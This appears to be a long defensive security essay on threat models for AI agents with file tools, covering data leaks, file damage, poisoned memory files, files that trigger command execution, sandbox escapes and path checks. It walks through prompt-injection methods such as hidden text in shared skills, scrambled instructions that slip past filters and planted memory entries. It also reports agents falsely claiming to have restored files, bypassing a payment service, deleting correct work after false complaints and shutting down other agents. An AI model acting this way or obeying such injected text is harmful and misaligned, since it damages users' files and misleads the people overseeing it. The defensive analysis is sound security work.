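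These agents used a shell tool to create the repositories. A file-only agent could not have created a new public location, but it could have used an existing one. Glow reports that 93% of the cases were in repositories under an employee's personal username, where a check of the company's GitHub account would not have found them. A company can also miss leaked files in a folder if an employee has connected a personal cloud drive to a work computer.

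Agents with file tools often also have an email, browser or messaging tool, any of which can send data to an address the model supplies. The newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a test by Itay Yashar of the security firm Varonis, who gave an agent a Gmail inbox with fake credentials and customer data. When a phishing message asked for access to a test system, the agent forwarded passwords and login keys to an outside address. The message was an ordinary confidence trick that also works on employees, so a filter that looks for hidden text might not catch it.

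The tool that sends the data out may belong to another agent. The Hacker News describes a flaw in Google's coding tool Antigravity, in which a hostile web page could lead the main agent to collect credentials and send them out through a browser subagent. The two agents don't have to run in the same session. If a file-only agent writes its notes to a folder that a web-browsing agent reads the next day, the owner has to draw both agents on the same diagram.

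**Logs and transcripts.** A record of an agent's session usually contains the results of its tool calls, including the text of any files it read. If the agent opened a password file, the record also contains those passwords, and it may be stored in a less protected folder than the original file.

A leak in November 2026 shows how such records become public without an attacker. Claude Code asks the user before it runs certain commands, and offers a "don't ask again" option. When a user chose it, Claude Code saved the approved command in a settings file in the project folder. Some of those commands contained passwords or keys, and developers then published the settings file on GitHub with the rest of their project. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's "Don't Ask Again" File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security firm Apiiro, which discovered the leak, found 2,539 credentials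 across 1,994 public repositories. According to InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026), some of them were in the projects' edit histories, in a settings file meant for sharing, and in chat transcripts stored with the code.

The saved approvals came from a shell tool, so a file-only agent would not have produced them, but it could still have produced the transcripts. The mistake was to assume that a file the harness keeps for its own use stays on the user's computer, even though it is in a folder the user regularly publishes. The harness can remove secrets before it saves the record, or keep the record outside the project.

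### Two attacks on agents with network access

In two well-known attacks from 2026, attackers stole a file through an agent that had more than file tools. Owners of file-only agents should check which tool each attack relied on before applying its lesson.

Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent for office work that the user gives access to a folder. Two days after Cowork's release in January 2026, the security firm PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, which showed that a hostile document could make the agent upload the user's files to an attacker. (A later account by NHI Mgmt Group credits another firm, ZioSec.) The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection* explains that the document was disguised as a "skill", a set of instructions that users share, and contained text too small and pale to see. When the user asked Cowork to apply the skill to some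 files, the hidden text made it run a command that uploaded the largest file.

To prevent such leaks, Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to a list of approved domains (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's own service was on the list, and the hidden text supplied the access key for the attacker's account there, so the file went into that account. The designers had assumed that a trusted address meant a trusted recipient. Many popular services, including cloud drives and code hosts, let anyone open an account at the same address, so checking only the address would fail for them too. A repair has to check which account receives the data.

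Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that the weakness first became known in Claude Code in October 2025. PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it, and had told users to avoid giving the agent access to sensitive local files. That advice is hard to follow with a product designed to work on users' documents. TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reports that Anthropic was preparing changes to the virtual machine that Cowork runs in. An agent with only file tools could not have made the upload, because that required a command and a network connection.

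The other attack, from October 2026, targeted GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that works in a terminal and can run commands and fetch web pages. *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the original research by the security firm Adversa AI. The researchers put the agent in autopilot mode, in which it does not stop to ask for approval, and had it read one web page. The page contained hidden instructions, scrambled to get past safety filters, which the agent unscrambled and followed. Twenty-eight seconds later, the contents of a file of production passwords arrived on the researchers' server, and nothing on the screen showed that any data had left.

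One model carried out the attack in half of the attempts, while two others refused. With model selection on "Auto", users neither choose nor see which model they get. Refusals are useful, but an owner who relies on them may get a different model in the next session.

GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability and said the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. This reasoning has some merit, since the agent did have permission to read the file and use the network. But developers constantly consult documentation and code written by strangers, so a coding agent that reads only trusted pages would be of little use. Whether or not the finding counts as a vulnerability, GitHub's position leaves the user responsible for deciding what the agent can read and where it can send data.

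### Closing one route and forgetting another

The bookkeeper's agent from the inventory shows how tracing works in practice. Suppose the accounts folder contains a payroll file, and a dishonest supplier wants it. The supplier can put text in front of the model by uploading an invoice, and the read tool can open the payroll file. Suppose also that the chat window loads images automatically. That completes a path:

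supplier's invoice → model → payroll file → reply with an image address → supplier's server

The bookkeeper can't stop the agent from reading invoices or accounts, because that is its job, but can more easily do without images in its replies. The bookkeeper turns off automatic image loading and sets the window to show web addresses as unclickable text. If the same invoice arrives again, the agent may still obey it, read the payroll file and write a web address containing the figures into its reply, but the window won't send a request to that address. If the agent has no other way to send data out, the supplier doesn't receive the payroll figures, although the model's provider still does.

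But the bookkeeper has forgotten how the invoices arrive. Suppliers upload them to a shared cloud folder, and a sync program copies them to the invoices folder on the computer. The bookkeeper thinks of this as a way for files to come in. The sync program works in both directions, however, and the link that lets suppliers upload files also lets them see what is in the folder. The move tool can reach both the accounts folder and the invoices folder. A new invoice could therefore carry an instruction to move the payroll file:

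supplier's invoice → model → move tool → invoices folder → sync program → shared cloud folder → supplier

The change to the chat window does not affect this path, because no data passes through the reply. The agent does not have to open the payroll file, so the file's contents need not reach the provider either. The supplier only has to look in the shared folder after the next sync.

There was a clue in the inventory's row for the delete tool, which mentioned a sync program that repeats deletions on colleagues' computers. But the row for the move tool gave the output's destination as "the disk", and the bookkeeper stopped tracing there. The bookkeeper should have continued the arrow to every program that copies files from the disk. An upload-only link for suppliers would close the route, as would a rule in the harness against moving files from the accounts folder to the invoices folder.

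## How writing and deleting files causes damage

An attacker can damage files even if the agent has no outbound route, which a data leak would need. The harm happens on the disk, so the attacker doesn't have to receive anything from the agent.

Suppose the bookkeeper has closed both routes to the payroll file, and then goes further by running the model on the same computer and blocking all of the agent's network traffic. Invoices still arrive, because the sync program is separate from the agent. A dishonest supplier uploads an invoice with an instruction to replace another supplier's bank account number with the dishonest supplier's own:

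supplier's invoice → model → write tool → payee record → accounting program → payment

The accounting program imports the changed record that night, and the next payment meant for the supplier goes to the attacker. The network block could not prevent this because the agent sent no data. The bookkeeper sent the money through an ordinary bank transfer.

An attacker who wants to damage files needs only one of Willison's three ingredients for data theft, untrusted content, plus an agent that can write files. An agent can also damage files by accident, without any untrusted content. Blocking network access helps somewhat, because an agent that can't browse reads less untrusted content, but it doesn't protect against text already in the folder.

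### Three kinds of damage

File damage varies in how soon someone notices it, which in turn affects how much the owner can repair.

| Kind | Example | How someone notices | How long that may take | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | the agent deletes a folder or empties a file | the file is missing or blank | minutes for a file in daily use, months for an archive | yes, if a copy exists that the agent could not reach |
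| Visible corruption | an edit breaks a spreadsheet's formulas | a program reports an error, or the page looks wrong | until someone next opens the file | usually, from an earlier version, though later work may go with it |
| Quiet alteration | a payee's account number changes | something outside the file contradicts it, such as a supplier's complaint | weeks or longer, possibly never | the file, if someone knows which version was right; payments already made, often not |

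Withholding the delete tool does not protect the contents of files, because a write tool can destroy just as much by replacing everything in an existing file. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent overwrote a whole file of credentials with a single variable. In others, Gemini CLI read only part of a long file and then wrote that part back as the whole file. A text-replacement tool in another product, Cline, emptied a file when it could not find the passage to replace, then falsely reported that it had restored the contents.

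Recovery depends on having a copy out of the agent's reach. Programmers often rely on Git, which records earlier versions of a project, but Git tracks only the files its users choose, and they usually leave out password files. Git also keeps its history in an ordinary folder inside the project, and one Cursor agent deleted that folder along with 90% of the project's files. A sync program can repeat a deletion on every connected computer, as the bookkeeper's does.

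*DocOps* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit documents, uses the term "destructive editing" for local edits that break a document's structure, such as its formulas, validation rules, headings or bookmarks. If a broken formula displays an error, the next person to open the spreadsheet will see it. But if the agent replaced the formula with its current result, the sheet looks right until someone changes an input.

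An altered record can still be well formed, without causing an error in the programs that read it. One agent in Zhong and colleagues' collection had to convert Cyrillic web addresses into the Latin-letter codes that computers use for them. It wrote incorrect codes into the settings of a live system, and one of them was a real address belonging to somebody else.

A user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar problem with refunds. A routine change of access keys had caused errors at a payment service. An agent treated the errors as a one-off glitch, bypassed the service and began editing refund records in the database. An agent with a write tool could do the same to a ledger kept in a file.

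By the time someone notices subtle tampering, recent backups may contain the altered file too. Restoring an older backup discards the legitimate changes made since, so the owner has to work out which entries are wrong and correct them one at a time.

### Damage from ordinary edits and false complaints

An agent can quietly alter files without an attacker. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of editing tasks that should cancel out, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by category and then merging them back. Any difference from the original is the model's error. After ten pairs, the documents had degraded by about half on average. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, degraded them by about a quarter.

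Newer models have since replaced these and probably do better. Between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, released 16 months apart, the share of the document that survived rose from 15% to 72%. The pattern of errors may persist even as the scores improve. About 80% of the degradation came from a few severe failures, each of which lowered the score by at least a tenth in one round trip, so a user who checks only a handful of edits could easily miss them. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. If that trend continues, better models will make fewer errors, but a larger share of them will be hard to notice.

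In the main experiment, the models output the edited documents directly. When Laban and colleagues gave four of them tools for reading files, writing files and running code, the final scores fell by another six points on average. The harness was basic, and a better one might reverse this result.

An attacker can also cause damage without telling the agent what to change. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when someone falsely blames an agent's finished, correct work for a later problem. The complaint didn't say what to change, and the agent couldn't access the facts that would have refuted it, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. Across 14 models running in Claude Code, the agents damaged correct work in 12.5% to 60% of runs.

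In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's security certificate setting for an error. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged that no replacement certificate existed and that the site needed the setting for secure connections, but deleted it anyway. When such complaints appeared in the project's own files, the agents accepted them and made the destructive change in 39.7% of runs. Mao and colleagues designed the tasks to be difficult, so this figure doesn't show how often it happens in normal work. A filter for planted commands may miss this kind of attack, because a false complaint may contain no command.

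### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues gathered the largest collection of real cases so far, with 290 public reports dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, where users report problems to a product's developers. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action.

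The researchers sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone had demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. They first worked through 100 reports by hand to define the categories. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed the rest and refined the definitions. The impact figures cover the 207 incidents and exploits, except those whose reports lacked the relevant detail.

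| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | 44% harmful writes, 39% deletions, 17% leaks of secrets |
| Where was the harm? | 42% reached outside the project: 15% system files, 14% users' own files, 13% secrets |
| How did the agent react? | 68% carried on as if nothing were wrong, 21% acknowledged the harm, 11% gave a false account |
| When did the user notice? | 83% immediately, 10% later, 8% never |
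| Could the user recover? | 31% easily, 29% with substantial effort, 40% not fully |

Harmful writes slightly outnumber deletions, which is another reason to treat the write tool as destructive. The 40% who could not fully recover include 23% who lost everything affected and 17% who lost part of it. The agent's own account is an unreliable way to detect damage, because in about four-fifths of the cases where its reaction is known, the agent either carried on or said something false.

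The model took wrong actions in 130 reports, compared with 21 reports of prompt injection. In 76 of those 130, it pursued the wrong goal, for instance by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it understood the task but went too far, and in 27 it used a tool incorrectly. Some reports involved more than one of these errors.

Nobody knows how many sessions ended without harm, so these figures don't give the rate of harm. The 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about Copilot can't be used to judge which product is safer, because they may only reflect how many people use each one and where they complain. People who lose a year's work are more likely to post about it than people who restore a file in a minute, so the 40% may overstate how often losses are permanent.

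Most of the agents in the collection also had a shell tool, and shell commands caused many of the worst losses, including wiped drives. The study does not compare file-only agents with others, so it can't show how much damage removing the shell would prevent. It does show that some would remain, since at least a dozen reports describe harm from built-in file tools alone. (The same researchers built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user approves them.)

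### How a changed file affects later sessions

Damage to a report or ledger has no wider effect until someone relies on the file, but damage to an agent's instruction file can affect everything the agent does afterwards. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code describes two kinds of file that carry information between sessions: CLAUDE.md, which users write to give the agent lasting instructions, and "auto memory", notes the model writes based on the user's corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of every conversation. The model treats them as context, not enforced settings, so it may follow or ignore a line planted by an attacker.

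An ordinary prompt injection works only while the hostile text is in the prompt. If the text gets the agent to save an instruction in its memory, the attacker needs only one successful write, as Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, point out. They describe four ways in which such a write can happen:

- The hostile text tells the agent to remember something.
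- The agent has a standing instruction to save useful facts, and the hostile text looks like one.
- The harness condenses a long conversation into saved notes, with the hostile text among them.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure that includes the attacker's step.

Only the first requires an explicit command to save something, so a filter that looks for such commands will miss the others. In tests on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, the attacks wrote to memory about 50% of the time, and later retrieval succeeded about 41% of the time.

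A later session can't reliably tell who wrote an entry in the agent's memory file. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes tests in which an add-on appended a section to this file, and the restarted agent treated the section as its own notes. Removing the add-on leaves the planted text in the file, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026). The owner also has to clean the file, and then check the work the agent did while the text was there.

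Researchers disagree about how easily outside text gets into these files. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) found it difficult to make Claude Code or Codex overwrite their own instruction files, but they tried this only in early exploration. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026) is better evidence on this point because it tested the attack systematically. It reports average success rates of 74% for OpenClaw and 67% for Claude Code at getting the instruction into persistent memory. A defensive prompt greatly reduced these writes but gave little protection once the instruction was in memory.

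Gadgil and colleagues mainly studied what happens after the text is in place. They planted instructions in the files of a fictional software engineer and ran each test ten times. In single sessions, the agents followed the instructions in 23% to 63% of trials on average, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 always refused to follow a rule that would have exposed the user's private login key. However, it left the rule in the file every time, and a weaker model might later obey it.

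The agents sometimes made the problem worse. With the same rule, Claude Haiku 4.5 added the harmful code in 60% of first sessions and in every later one, apparently because the code it had already written made the rule look normal. GPT-5.2 copied a planted instruction from an ordinary preferences file into AGENTS.md, where it would load automatically without further action by the attacker.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that kept shared rules in a file an outsider could edit. The outsider added invented "holidays", each with its own instructions. The agent then tried to shut down other agents, removed people from a chat server, sent unauthorised emails and passed the altered rules to other agents.

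A file-only agent could not send those emails, but it could write the instruction that leads another agent to send them. Anyone who can steer an agent with write access to a shared instruction file can influence every agent that loads it, including those with more tools. (Settings files that programs execute carry a separate risk, because they can run a command even if no model reads them.)

### An experiment with malicious memory files

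In *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (October 2026), Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller tested whether a planted project memory file (CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md) makes an agent write less secure code. In the files, they presented the removal of safety checks as good engineering and never asked for a vulnerability. They phrased this as a recommendation in one version and as a forceful demand in the other.

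The researchers chose 36 tasks, three for each of 12 types of weakness, in which an agent fills in a missing piece of real C or C++ code. They ran each task without a memory file and with each version of the malicious one, using three set-ups: Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode with Qwen 3.8 27B, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. They counted code as secure if it compiled and did not crash on an input known to crash the vulnerable version.

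The malicious files changed the share of secure code by between -8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across agents or versions. Four of the six changes were increases. The researchers also compared results for the same task with and without a malicious file. Only 30 of the 204 pairs differed in security, and the code written with the file was the secure one in 15 of them, about the split that chance variation would produce.

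With one run per task, the study can't distinguish a change of fewer than six of the 36 tasks (about 17 percentage points) from chance, so it could easily have missed a harmful effect of, for example, ten points. Still, the even split makes it unlikely that these files ruin most of the code these agents write. The result also applies only to vague advice about coding style. When Gadgil and colleagues planted specific instructions, such as to install a particular outdated package, some models followed them in most trials.

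Claude Code named the file in about two-thirds of its final messages to the user, while OpenCode mentioned it almost only in its reasoning, which a developer may never read. In 18 sessions the agent called the file an attack in its reasoning, but it mentioned the file in the final message in only four of them. Spotting the attack also did not guarantee secure code. On one task, DeepSeek identified the file as hostile in its reasoning and planned to ignore it, but wrote insecure code, although it had written secure code for that task without the file.

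## When writing a file leads to running a command

The strongest objection to treating a file-only agent as unable to run commands is that it may be able to write auto-run files, which another program later runs or takes instructions from. Whether it can depends on the computer it works on. The owner can check by comparing the files the agent can write with the auto-run files on that computer.

### The overlap test

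If the agent can write any file that some program will execute or take instructions from, the threat model must include code execution, meaning that an attacker could run code of their choice on the computer. If the agent can't write any such file, the threat model can leave code execution out as long as that stays true.

W includes every location where the agent can create, replace or move a file, even if no file exists there yet. For example, an editor may look for a settings file in a folder that has never had one, and the agent can create it. A move tool counts as well as a write tool, because it can put a stranger's file where a program will look for it. If a sync program copies the agent's folder to a colleague's laptop, W includes the copies too, and the owner has to consider the colleague's programs when working out X. If the check on the allowed folder is faulty, W may also include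 locations the owner didn't intend.

Besides scripts, X includes settings files that can name a command for a program to run, and agent instruction files if the agent that loads them has a shell tool. It doesn't include files that programs treat only as data, even if changing them does harm. For example, the bookkeeper's accounting program will pay whichever account the payee record names, but it won't run a command typed into the record.

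An attack can still fail when there is an overlap, because the attacker has to steer the model, the harness may prompt the user for approval before writing, and the other program has to open the file. The test only shows the owner whether to analyse this route.

In *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) of the security firm Pillar describe a similar test in words. They ask what an agent can write, which components read what it writes, and which of those components run code outside the agent's restrictions. The firm found seven ways past the restrictions on four coding agents: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In at least four of the seven, the agent wrote a file inside the project folder, as its sandbox allowed, and a program outside the sandbox later acted on it. The designers had assumed that an agent confined to the project folder could not affect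 the rest of the computer.

According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, three vendors patched their products, while Google downgraded its two findings. Google's reason was that an attacker would first have to trick the user or get them to trust a hostile project. That makes an attack less likely, but it does not remove the overlap. (Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff.)

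### Classes of auto-run file

*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes an experimental system for confining coding agents, with rules for files that other tools run. Those rules and the attacks in the paper cover most of the following classes.

| Class | Examples | What runs or obeys the file | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up entries | the start-up file of a command shell, in the user's home directory | the shell | when the user next opens a terminal |
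| Editor settings and tasks | files in the `.vscode` and `.idea` folders | the code editor | when the user opens the folder, or as soon as the file changes |
| Agent settings | files in the `.claude` and `.cursor` folders | an agent's harness | when an agent starts, stops or reaches another set point |
| Version-control configuration | files in the `.git` folder, `.gitattributes` | Git, and editors that call it | during a routine Git operation |
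| Build and test scripts | a Makefile, a test, a workflow in the `.github` folder | a build program, a test runner or a server that checks changes | at the next build, test or upload |
| Source code | any program file in the project | whoever runs the finished program | at the next run, perhaps on a customer's computer |

Start-up entries are usually the easiest to keep out of W because they are outside the project folder, though an agent that can write anywhere in the home directory can still reach them. The other classes are harder to exclude because their files are among those a coding agent has to edit.

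An owner can't define X with a list of folder names alone. Git treats any folder that contains certain files as a repository (a project whose history it tracks), so a rule that protects only a folder named `.git` misses a repository under another name. Editors similarly recognise a Python virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of the Python interpreter, by its contents. Commey's rules protect the files that make a folder count as a repository or an environment, whatever its name.

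Restricting the agent's commands does not solve the problem either. Commey tested eight "handoff" attacks, in which the agent plants a file that a tool outside its control runs later. All eight succeeded against one test set-up that combined a list of permitted tools with a sandbox around commands, modelled on those in commercial agents. Five planted the file with an ordinary write, so an agent with only file tools could attempt them too, while the other three used a Python script. The attacks involving editors and agent settings counted as successes once the hostile file was in place, because the test could not operate an editor. For the three attacks that did not involve editors or agent settings, the test also ran the developer's next step, and the planted command ran.

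### Editor settings

Of the more than 30 IDEsaster flaws, 24 have a CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue of known flaws. Both totals include data leaks, such as the schema attack, as well as settings flaws. Among the examples that The Hacker News lists, seven CVE numbers concern settings files.

Some of these flaws involved settings that tell an editor where to find a helper program, such as one that checks code for errors. Injected text could make the agent point the setting to an attacker's file, which the editor then ran. GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed.dev and Claude Code had flaws of this kind, and Claude Code's developers responded with a security warning. Other flaws, in Copilot, Cursor and Roo Code, involved the file that describes a workspace made up of several folders.

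Both kinds of attack required the harness to accept the agent's writes without asking the user. According to The Hacker News, this was the default for files inside the project folder, so the command could run without any action by the user. The developers had treated these writes as low-risk because they stayed inside the project, but a file's location does not show which programs will act on its contents.

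Asking the user to review an edit helps only if it happens before the edit is written to disk. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes a security assessment of Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, a widely used code editor. The edit tool showed each change with buttons to keep or undo it, but only after saving the change to disk. VS Code reloaded some settings files after every change, and those files could contain a command for starting an MCP server. In the test, the agent changed the settings and a calculator opened before the researcher could respond.

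The mistake was treating a review of edits already made as approval to make them. VS Code has since stopped the agent from editing files outside the workspace, and GitHub announced that the editor would ask for confirmation before edits to sensitive files such as settings. An agent that can edit its own permission settings can give itself more authority, as in the Copilot flaw CVE-2025-53773. Wiz's *CVE-2025-53773* dates the flaw to August 2025, and Microsoft's *CVE-2025-53773 GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* lists a fixed version.

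### The Git and Filesystem servers

The overlap can also appear when an owner combines tools that seem safe individually. In January 2026 the security firm Cyata reported that an attacker could run code when Anthropic's official Git and Filesystem MCP servers were used together, though neither offered a shell tool. The Git server performs version-control operations, and the Filesystem server reads and writes files.

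Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic's Official Git MCP Server* explains that the Git server could turn any folder into a repository. The Filesystem server could write that repository's configuration, which can name commands for Git to run. A routine operation by the Git server then ran the attacker's command. In the test's terms, the Filesystem server supplied W, and the Git server supplied a program that made some of those files part of X. An agent's owner could have read the descriptions of both servers without finding a tool that runs commands. A code editor's built-in write tool could replace the Filesystem server in this attack.

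One of Cyata's early ideas was to use Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set points. This failed because the operating system runs a hook only if the file is marked executable, and neither the Filesystem server nor the editors' write tools set that mark. An agent can still cause a command to run by writing a Git configuration file, which doesn't need the mark because Git only reads the file and then runs the command named in it.

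Cyata found three flaws in the Git server, and the maintainers repaired each differently:

- The tool for creating repositories accepted any location on the computer. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), a record from Spain's National Cybersecurity Institute, the maintainers removed the tool in version 2025.9.25, because the server was meant to work only on existing repositories.
- An owner could start the server with a limit to one repository, but the server never compared later requests with that limit. The repair in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) works out the real location of each requested path and checks that it lies inside the permitted repository.
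- Two tools passed text from the model to Git's command line unchecked, so Git could mistake a value for an option and overwrite a file. The repair in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025) rejects values that look like options and checks that the rest refer to something in the repository.

Arghire reports in *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure* that Anthropic had fixed all three flaws by version 2025.12.18, the minimum version Cyata recommends.

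The process took six months, partly because the flaws looked less serious in the first report. In June 2025 Cyata reported that paths were unchecked and could be used to read files, and the report was marked "informative". Anthropic reopened it in July, after Cyata had shown code execution. INCIBE still rates each of the three flaws as medium severity. An owner can learn little from a rating for a flaw in one server about what an agent can do with both that server and a write tool.

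### Emptying the overlap

The objection fails if the owner can keep W and X from overlapping. The owner can protect particular paths to remove files from W, have the agent write to a separate data folder, or make sure no program runs what the agent produces.

Some coding agents already protect certain paths. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex's default sandbox keeps the `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders read-only, even inside a project the agent can edit. Claude Code gives writes to protected paths more scrutiny but does not always refuse them. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that it never approves these writes automatically, except in sessions where the user has allowed it to bypass permission checks. In its warning about bypassing those checks, Anthropic names the `.git`, `.claude`, `.vscode`, `.idea` and `.husky` folders. The `.husky` folder commonly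 holds scripts that Git runs.

OpenAI's list does not include the two editor folders, so a Codex user who opens the same project in an editor may still have an overlap between the files the agent can write and the files that can trigger commands. OpenAI says it protects `.agents` and `.codex` when those folders exist, so an owner should test whether the agent can create them when they don't.

Protection can work well for the files on the list. None of the eight handoff attacks succeeded against Commey's full system, which blocked the three that used Python and held the five ordinary writes for a person to review. But the held writes are stopped only if the reviewer refuses them, so an owner should not count them as blocked. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts accumulated.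 Most prompts concern harmless actions, so the approval rate for attacks may be different.

Commey also acknowledges that the list needs maintenance. If a developer installs a tool that runs some other kind of file, the rules won't cover that kind until somebody adds it. The rules also interfere with legitimate work. The system completed 43 of 46 single operations, with eight approval prompts, but only four of seven longer workflows. One workflow failed because creating a virtual environment requires the agent to write files that the rules protect. The other two failed because of restrictions on starting programs and on one way of saving changes in Git.

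A separate data folder is often more reliable because the owner doesn't need a complete list of auto-run files. The owner only needs to know which programs look in that folder, and can choose one that no editor, build program or other agent ever opens. This protection can fail if a person or a script copies everything from the data folder into a project, because the copies may end up where a program runs them automatically.

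The owner can also make X smaller by changing the programs that read the files. VS Code has a restricted mode that stops tasks from running automatically and limits some settings, and GitHub recommends it for projects the user does not fully trust. Such a mode has to take effect before the program reads the folder. Anthropic describes three reports of Claude Code running code from a project before the user had agreed to trust it. In the simplest case, a downloaded project contained a settings file with a hook, and Claude Code read the file at start-up, before asking whether the user trusted the project. The developers fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user to accept before it reads the project's settings.

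The fix protects someone who opens a stranger's project. It would not stop an agent from planting a hook in a project the user trusts, because the user has already answered the question. Preventing that requires removing the settings file from W.

### A filing assistant and a coding assistant

The reply can succeed for the bookkeeper's agent. The agent needs to write only to the invoices and accounts folders, so those make up W. A document viewer, a spreadsheet program, the accounting program and the sync program read the files in these folders. If all four treat the files as data, W and X do not overlap, and the threat model can focus on leaks and damage to files.

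Spreadsheets can contain macros, which are small programs. Some office software runs macros without a warning if the file is in a folder the user has marked as trusted. If the accounts folder is trusted, the agent could allow a supplier's macro to run just by moving the supplier's spreadsheet there. The bookkeeper can remove the trusted mark from the folder, or have the harness reject file types that can contain macros.

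The result also depends on what other people do. If a colleague opens the synced accounts folder in a code editor to fix a data file, the editor may look there for settings and tasks. If the bookkeeper widens the agent's access to the whole home directory to save time, W will include the shell's start-up file. Each change can create an overlap even though the agent's tools stay the same, so the owner should repeat the test before approving either change.

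Folder permissions partly help. Anthropic offers three modes for folders in Claude Cowork: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. Read-only access removes the folder from W. The mode without deletion protects against some losses but doesn't reduce the overlap, because the agent can still create and change files.

Keeping the files an agent can write separate from the files that get executed doesn't work for a coding assistant, because its product is code. The owner can protect the editor settings and the Git configuration, but the assistant must be able to write the program the user asked for, and someone intends to run that program. Restricting the assistant to a data folder only delays the problem until the developer copies the code out. Never running the code would defeat the purpose of writing it.

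Ark, a research agent described in *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), copies the project to a temporary folder and works only there. Its file tools check that every path stays inside the copy. The model cannot choose a command, because Ark runs only pytest, which runs a Python project's tests. Ark also shows the user each proposed change and waits for approval before applying it.

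These measures remove the general shell tool and much of the risk that comes with it. But the fixed command, pytest, runs the project's tests and the code they call, and Ark edits those files. If the user approves a change that contains a malicious line, that line can run the next time the tests do. The path checks apply only to Ark's file tools, so they do not restrict what the tested code does.

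Even if Ark ran no tests, the developer would eventually run them. Commey accepts that no path rule can deal with an edited test or Makefile, which runs when the developer next builds the project, and that someone has to review the change to judge it. The threat model for a coding assistant therefore has to include code execution, even if the assistant has no shell tool. The owner can still decide where the code runs and what it can reach.

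### How it differs from a shell tool

An overlap between W and X does not give an attacker everything a shell tool would. A shell tool runs the command at once, and the harness returns the output to the model, which can correct a mistake and try again. An attacker who plants a file depends on another program, and has to guess which programs the user has and how they read their settings. A wrong guess may leave a file that does nothing, and the model normally gets no output that would reveal the mistake.

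The delay before the command runs can give the owner time to find the file. A changed Makefile may sit in the project for days before the next build, and a developer who reviews changes can catch it. The delay varies with the program, as the calculator in GitHub's test shows. Cohen and colleagues point out that a program on a developer's computer may pick up a new file within microseconds, so an owner who relies on reviewing changes later needs to know how soon each program reads them.

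The attack also leaves a file behind, which a command run directly may not. An investigator may be able to learn what ran from the planted file, and confirm from the harness's log that the agent wrote it. The file may not last, because the attacker's command can delete it or restore the original version after running. The evidence can also be hard to interpret if nobody can tell the agent's changes from the user's. Cohen and colleagues recommend recording whether the user, the project or the agent created each file, and when a program outside the sandbox runs one.

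An attacker who can wait for an editor or terminal to load a planted settings file may get more access that way than through the agent's shell tool. A harness may run the agent's commands in a sandbox, but the editor or terminal usually runs outside it, with all of the user's permissions.

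## Checking that the agent stays inside its allowed folder

The bookkeeper's conclusions about leaks, damage and running commands assume that the agent stays in the invoices and accounts folders. If the file tools accept a path outside them, the agent may also reach the bookkeeper's login keys, or a start-up file where a planted command would run at the next login. The threat model therefore depends on the path check, the code that decides whether a requested path is inside an allowed folder.

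### Steps of a safe check

The text of a path does not always show where it leads. Two dots (`..`) mean the folder above, and a symbolic link can send the operating system to a different part of the disk. The check has to find out which file the operating system would actually open. If the allowed folder is `/srv/docs`, a safe check goes like this:

1. Make the path absolute. A relative path such as `reports/may.txt` has no fixed meaning until the tool joins it to a starting folder.
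2. Resolve every `..` and every symbolic link, both in the requested path and in the path of the allowed folder.
3. Compare the two results one component at a time, where a component is a name between slashes.
4. Refuse the request if any step produces an error.
5. Open the object that passed the check, without looking up the path a second time.

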